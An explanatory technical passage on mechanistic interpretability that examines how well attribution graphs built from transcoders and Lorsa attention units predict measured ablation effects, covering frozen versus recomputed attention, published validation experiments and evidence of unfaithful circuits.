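Whole attention heads are awkward units to clamp because a head may have several functions and may share a function with other heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active attention units. Using a two-layer model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers and Lorsa in place of its attention layers, researchers recovered an induction circuit by alternately tracing edges and ablating query-key interactions, but the model was too limited for them to find much else.

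In February 2026, the Fudan University team behind OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* library introduced Complete Replacement Models, which combine Lorsa with transcoders in larger models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa units appear as nodes, and selecting one lists the features and feature pairs that contribute most to where it attends.

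With Lorsa, a researcher can clamp or free a unit smaller than an attention head. In a Lorsa graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, she could suppress "Aunt" and let everything recompute, then repeat the run while holding the unit that copies "Sally" at its original value. If most of the drop in the "Sally" prediction disappeared, that unit carried most of the effect.

To do this in the underlying model, she would have to cancel the change in the unit's contribution to the attention layer's output, as with feature B earlier, and rely on Lorsa's estimate of the size of that contribution.

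### Running the same edit both ways

A graph with frozen attention doesn't model how attention patterns respond to an edit. If its predictions differ from the results of a fully free run, the graph may contain a mistake, or the edit may have had an effect through attention that the graph leaves out. To separate these causes, a researcher can make the same edit in two runs, holding the attention patterns at their recorded values in one and recomputing them in the other. Both runs should recompute the MLP layers, and both must treat the normalization denominators the same way.

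| Attention frozen | Attention recomputed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the graph | Matches the graph | Changes in attention matter little here, or their effects cancel |
| Matches the graph | Differs from the graph | The graph fits the effects it covers, and attention accounts for the mismatch |
| Differs from the graph | Differs from the graph | The graph misses something outside attention patterns, such as a backup feature |
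| Differs from the graph | Matches the graph | An effect through attention probably hides a mistake in the graph |

Suppose a graph predicts that an edit will lower a logit by 3. If the logit falls by 2.9 with attention frozen and by 6 with it recomputed, there is no reason to reject the graph, but the graph is a poor guide to what the edit does in normal use. If the logit falls by only 0.5 with attention frozen, the mismatch must have a cause other than changes in attention.

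Later MLP layers also contribute to the difference between the runs with fixed and recomputed attention patterns. New patterns change the input to these layers, which may amplify or offset the change. To measure the effect of the new patterns without the edit, a researcher can insert them into a run on the original prompt, as in the looped-transformer paper.

A large difference may also be partly an artifact of the edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare copying a whole state from another run with copying only the part along one direction. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the state and $a$ the direction that raises a head's score fastest, with its length giving the rate. To a first approximation, copying the whole state changes the score by $a^{\top}\Delta$, while copying along the best single direction changes it by

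$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^{\top}\Delta + \|a\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

If $a$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged. But if their lengths are 2 and 3, the single direction raises the score by 3, which multiplies that position's weight relative to any other by about 20. A feature edit also moves the state along a chosen direction, so it could attract attention that the model would not give it on ordinary text. Repeating the comparison with smaller edits would show whether attention shifts only when the edit is large.

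## How well graph predictions match measured effects

A case study can show that a graph was right about a few supernodes on one prompt, but not how often graphs are right. Researchers estimate that by ablating many features one at a time and correlating the measured effects with numbers calculated from the graph. Much of this evidence comes from three experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, two of which used constrained patching. A later study of image generators let the whole model recompute.

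### From a feature to the output

Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and ablated every feature with constrained patching, trying several ranges of layers. They measured each effect as the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the ablation. This is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. For small changes it is approximately

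$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the list of changes in the logits and the variance weights each token by its original probability $p$. Doubling all the logit changes therefore quadruples the KL divergence. On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line, which suits the correlation between logarithms that they used.

Of the three predictors of the KL divergence compared, the feature's influence score on the output did best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

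The small network with features $a$, $b$ and the backup $r$ shows why a sum over paths can beat a direct edge:

| Feature removed | Activation | Direct edge to $y$ | Influence on $y$ | Drop in $y$, later features free | Drop in $y$, later features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $b$ | 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |

When later features can respond, removing $a$ has a larger effect than removing $b$. The influence score ranks them in that order, but the direct edge does not, because it omits $a$'s effect through $b$. When all later features are clamped, the direct edge predicts the drop from each removal exactly, while the influence score ranks the two in the wrong order.

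The best predictor should therefore depend on the patching range. When the range runs to the last layer, the direct edge should be the best predictor or close to it. Since the influence score did better overall, a substantial part of the ablations' effect probably passed through intermediate features. Clamping doesn't guarantee these indirect effects, so this result is better evidence for the graphs than a confirmed edge is. However, it only compares predictors, and the influence score could predict better than two weak alternatives without being accurate.

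### From one feature to another

In their second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and recorded how the features after it changed. For a source in layer $i$, the patching range was $i$ to $i+2$. They compared the source's influence on a target $t$ with the relative change in the target's activation,

$$\frac{|a_t^{\text{ablated}} - a_t|}{a_t}$$

and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the pairs with more influence always show larger effects, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. At 0.72, one ranking accounts for about half of the variance in the other.

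They also plotted the pairs for three prompts from their case studies. Few pairs had a large influence score but no effect, or a small score but a large effect. They conclude that influence is a fairly good proxy for real effects in the model, which seems reasonable as a claim about rankings.

The correlation can't show whether an arrow has the wrong sign, because influence scores are unsigned and the researchers took the absolute value of the measured change to match. If every excitatory arrow in a graph were marked as inhibitory and vice versa, the correlation would still be 0.72.

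The procedure itself may also produce some of the agreement, because targets up to layer $i+3$ receive only the source's direct effect. This is an inference from the procedure; Ameisen and colleagues do not report it. The 18-layer model has 17 layers with MLPs, which make 136 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. Of those pairs, 45 are at most three layers apart, so about a third of the feature pairs would fall in this group if features were spread evenly over the layers.

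Even for nearby targets, influence scores can disagree with measured effects, because the score measures a feature's share of the target's input while the experiment measures the relative change in the target's activation. Suppose a target receives +10 from one feature and −8 from another, so its activation is 2. By absolute value, their shares of its input are 0.56 and 0.44. Removing the excitatory feature switches the target off, a relative change of 1, while removing the inhibitory one raises its activation to 10, a relative change of 4. The feature with less influence has four times the effect, even though both edge weights are exactly correct.

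So the design could push the correlation up or down, and 0.72 doesn't mean that 72% of the arrows are correct.

### The same perturbation in both models

In the third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the underlying model by making the same change in both at a single token position, with attention patterns frozen. The underlying model's MLP layers responded to the change, while in the replacement model the transcoder features responded and inactive features could switch on, much as in iterative patching.

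Researchers have tried adding a random direction to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, and changing a feature in an earlier layer. They think the last method keeps the model closest to states it normally reaches. A random direction may have little effect on the model, while encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

At each later layer they subtracted the clean activations from the perturbed ones, which gives the change in each model. Call these changes $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{mod}}$. The cosine similarity $c$ between them measures whether they point in the same direction. If $g$ is the length of $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ divided by the length of $\Delta_{\text{mod}}$, and the squared error is scaled by the size of the underlying model's change, then

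$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{rep}} - \Delta_{\text{mod}}\|^2}{\|\Delta_{\text{mod}}\|^2} = 1 + g^2 - 2gc$$

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. With $c = 0.8$, the formula gives an error of 0.4 when $g$ is either 1 or 0.6. The two figures therefore fit a replacement model whose changes point roughly 37 degrees away from the true direction and are either about the right size or about 60% of it. Both figures are averages, so this is only a rough picture.

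The discrepancy compounds over later layers. The predicted change's direction becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can become very inaccurate. Suppose that after several layers the cosine similarity is 0.5 and the replacement model's change is three times as large as the measured change. The normalized error is then 1 + 9 − 3 = 7, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that predicted and measured effects differ because the replacement model freezes its normalization denominators. In the underlying model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the denominator, which dampens the change.

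Larger dictionaries didn't improve the predictions, even though they reconstruct the model's activations better. The predicted direction was about equally accurate at all dictionary sizes, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, and errors in magnitude were worse with larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their normalized error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think cross-layer transcoders may have an advantage over several layers because their features can reach distant layers in fewer steps.

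### Why case studies can succeed anyway

Many case studies worked even though the replacement model predicts changes poorly after several layers, a discrepancy that Ameisen and colleagues themselves raise. The coarseness of the case-study tests explains much of it.

The whole-model comparison counts errors in every direction of the residual stream, including many unrelated to the behavior being studied. A case study covers a few supernodes and the most likely tokens, and usually checks only whether each goes up or down. A prediction can be wrong about most of the residual stream and still be right about whether those few items go up or down.

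Predictions are also more reliable for groups of features than for single features. Suppose a graph predicts that each of six features will fall by 1, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5. Each feature has about a 25% chance of rising instead, but the group's total has only about a 5% chance of rising because the errors partly cancel. The errors for features in a real supernode are probably correlated, so grouping would help less.

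Supernode tests are also more likely to succeed when the edits are strong and the layer ranges are chosen for their large effect. The intervention runs in the underlying model, so errors that build up in a chain of transcoders affect only the prediction. If the prediction is just that a logit will fall, a large error in the predicted size of the fall doesn't matter. A supernode test can therefore succeed even when the graph would badly misjudge how far a distant feature moves.

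### A test with nothing clamped

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) provide an independent measurement from image generation in *DifFRACT*. They traced graphs in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns noise into an image over four steps. The model processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders for both streams and built graphs with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, as is done for language models. Each graph explains one feature at one step.

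To test a graph, researchers took its 30 most influential features and ablated each one in the original model by subtracting its contribution from the MLP output at one position. They then ran the rest of the model unmodified, so later MLP layers, attention patterns and normalization denominators could respond. They compared the resulting preactivation changes in the other 29 features with the graph's influence scores.

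| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
| Sample | 20 prompts, every feature ablated | 86 graphs, 30 features each |
| MLP layers | Clamped from $i$ to $i+2$, then free | Free |
| Attention patterns | Frozen | Recomputed |
| Measured change | Relative change in activation | Change in preactivation |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 for image targets, 0.55 for text targets |

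The comparison with 0.72 is loose, since almost everything in the table differs. But the image result weakens the suspicion that the agreement comes mainly from clamping, because the graphs still ranked the effects well in this free design. Here, only a target in the next layer receives only the direct effect, and even there the attention patterns and denominators can change.

The lower figures don't show that a free run is harder to predict either. Mazur and colleagues didn't divide each change by the target's original value, so features that naturally take large values can show large changes even when the source has little influence on them. They also looked only at the most influential features, which usually lowers a correlation because it leaves less variation to explain.

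Strong connections were easier to predict than weak ones. Pearson correlations, which depend heavily on the largest values, averaged 0.77 for image targets and 0.74 for text targets. Measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more among pairs with similar low or moderate influence scores. A researcher can therefore trust a graph's strongest connections more than its ordering of the weaker ones.

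The share of a feature's input that a graph accounts for is a poor guide to how well the graph predicts an ablation. Features accounted for 84% of the explained quantity in text graphs and only 46% in image graphs, where reconstruction errors made up another 30%. Yet the image graphs had the higher rank correlation. Mazur and colleagues also ran the test on two other image generators, with 80 graphs each. The sum of the edges in those graphs fell short of the target's preactivation by an average of 25% and 61%, compared with 8% for the first model's image graphs. The Spearman correlations were only slightly lower, at about 0.62 and 0.58.

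Mazur and colleagues note that the 86 targets came from their case studies and aren't an independent sample. But they didn't choose graphs by whether an intervention worked, and they didn't hand-pick the feature pairs within a graph.

Averages also hide a lot of variation between graphs. For image targets, individual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.90. An average of 0.72 over 20 prompts is likewise a poor basis for trusting the next graph someone traces. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a similar problem in circuit discovery generally. Estimates from causal mediation analysis varied a lot between inputs from the same distribution, and faster approximations varied more. The resulting circuits were unstable under almost every change the researchers tried, including paraphrased prompts.

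No published study seems to run both constrained patching and free propagation on the same graphs and report how well the graphs predict the effects of each. Hanna and Ameisen compared free and frozen features on the same prompts, but they measured the model's choice of words, not how closely effects matched a graph's scores. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.72 would remain if Ameisen and colleagues let all the layers recompute.

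### Good predictions from the wrong circuit

A graph could still have the wrong steps even if its predictions correlated highly with measured effects. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model that computes logical functions, where the researchers know the true circuit. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behavior.

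The sparsity penalty used in training can encourage a cross-layer transcoder to represent two steps of a model's computation with one feature. Suppose layer 1 of the model computes A, and layer 2 reads A to compute B. An accurate description needs two active features, but the transcoder can reconstruct both layers' outputs with a single layer 1 feature that contributes A to the first layer's output and B to the second's.

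Removing that feature over both layers would remove A and B, as the graph predicts, so the experiment wouldn't reveal the missing step. Removing only the feature's contribution to layer 1 and letting layer 2 recompute would reveal it. B would disappear in the real model, but the graph has no arrow through which losing A could affect B.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behavior in real language models. This may partly explain why larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better without responding to perturbations more faithfully, although nobody has shown that it does. The work was a one-week research sprint, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary.

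The problem can also occur in other kinds of transcoders. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the example of a model that computes absolute value with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. A transcoder feature that recognizes only the input 3 and outputs 3 would match the model perfectly on that input. But if the input were changed to 2, the model would output 2, while the feature might still output 3 or switch off.

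Lindsey and colleagues had reported that Haiku plans its rhymes, with features for the planned word active at the line break before the line is written. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to replicate this on small open models with open cross-layer transcoders. It reproduced the shape of the original intervention curve and located where the intervention acts, but it did not find the planned-word features that would explain the effect at the line break with any of its probes.

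The small models may work differently from Haiku. The original study also didn't report steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to find suitable settings themselves. The same intervention procedure led to different conclusions depending on how they found the features. Searching for features with similar decoder vectors turned up ones close to the point where the model produces the word, while attribution turned up planning features.
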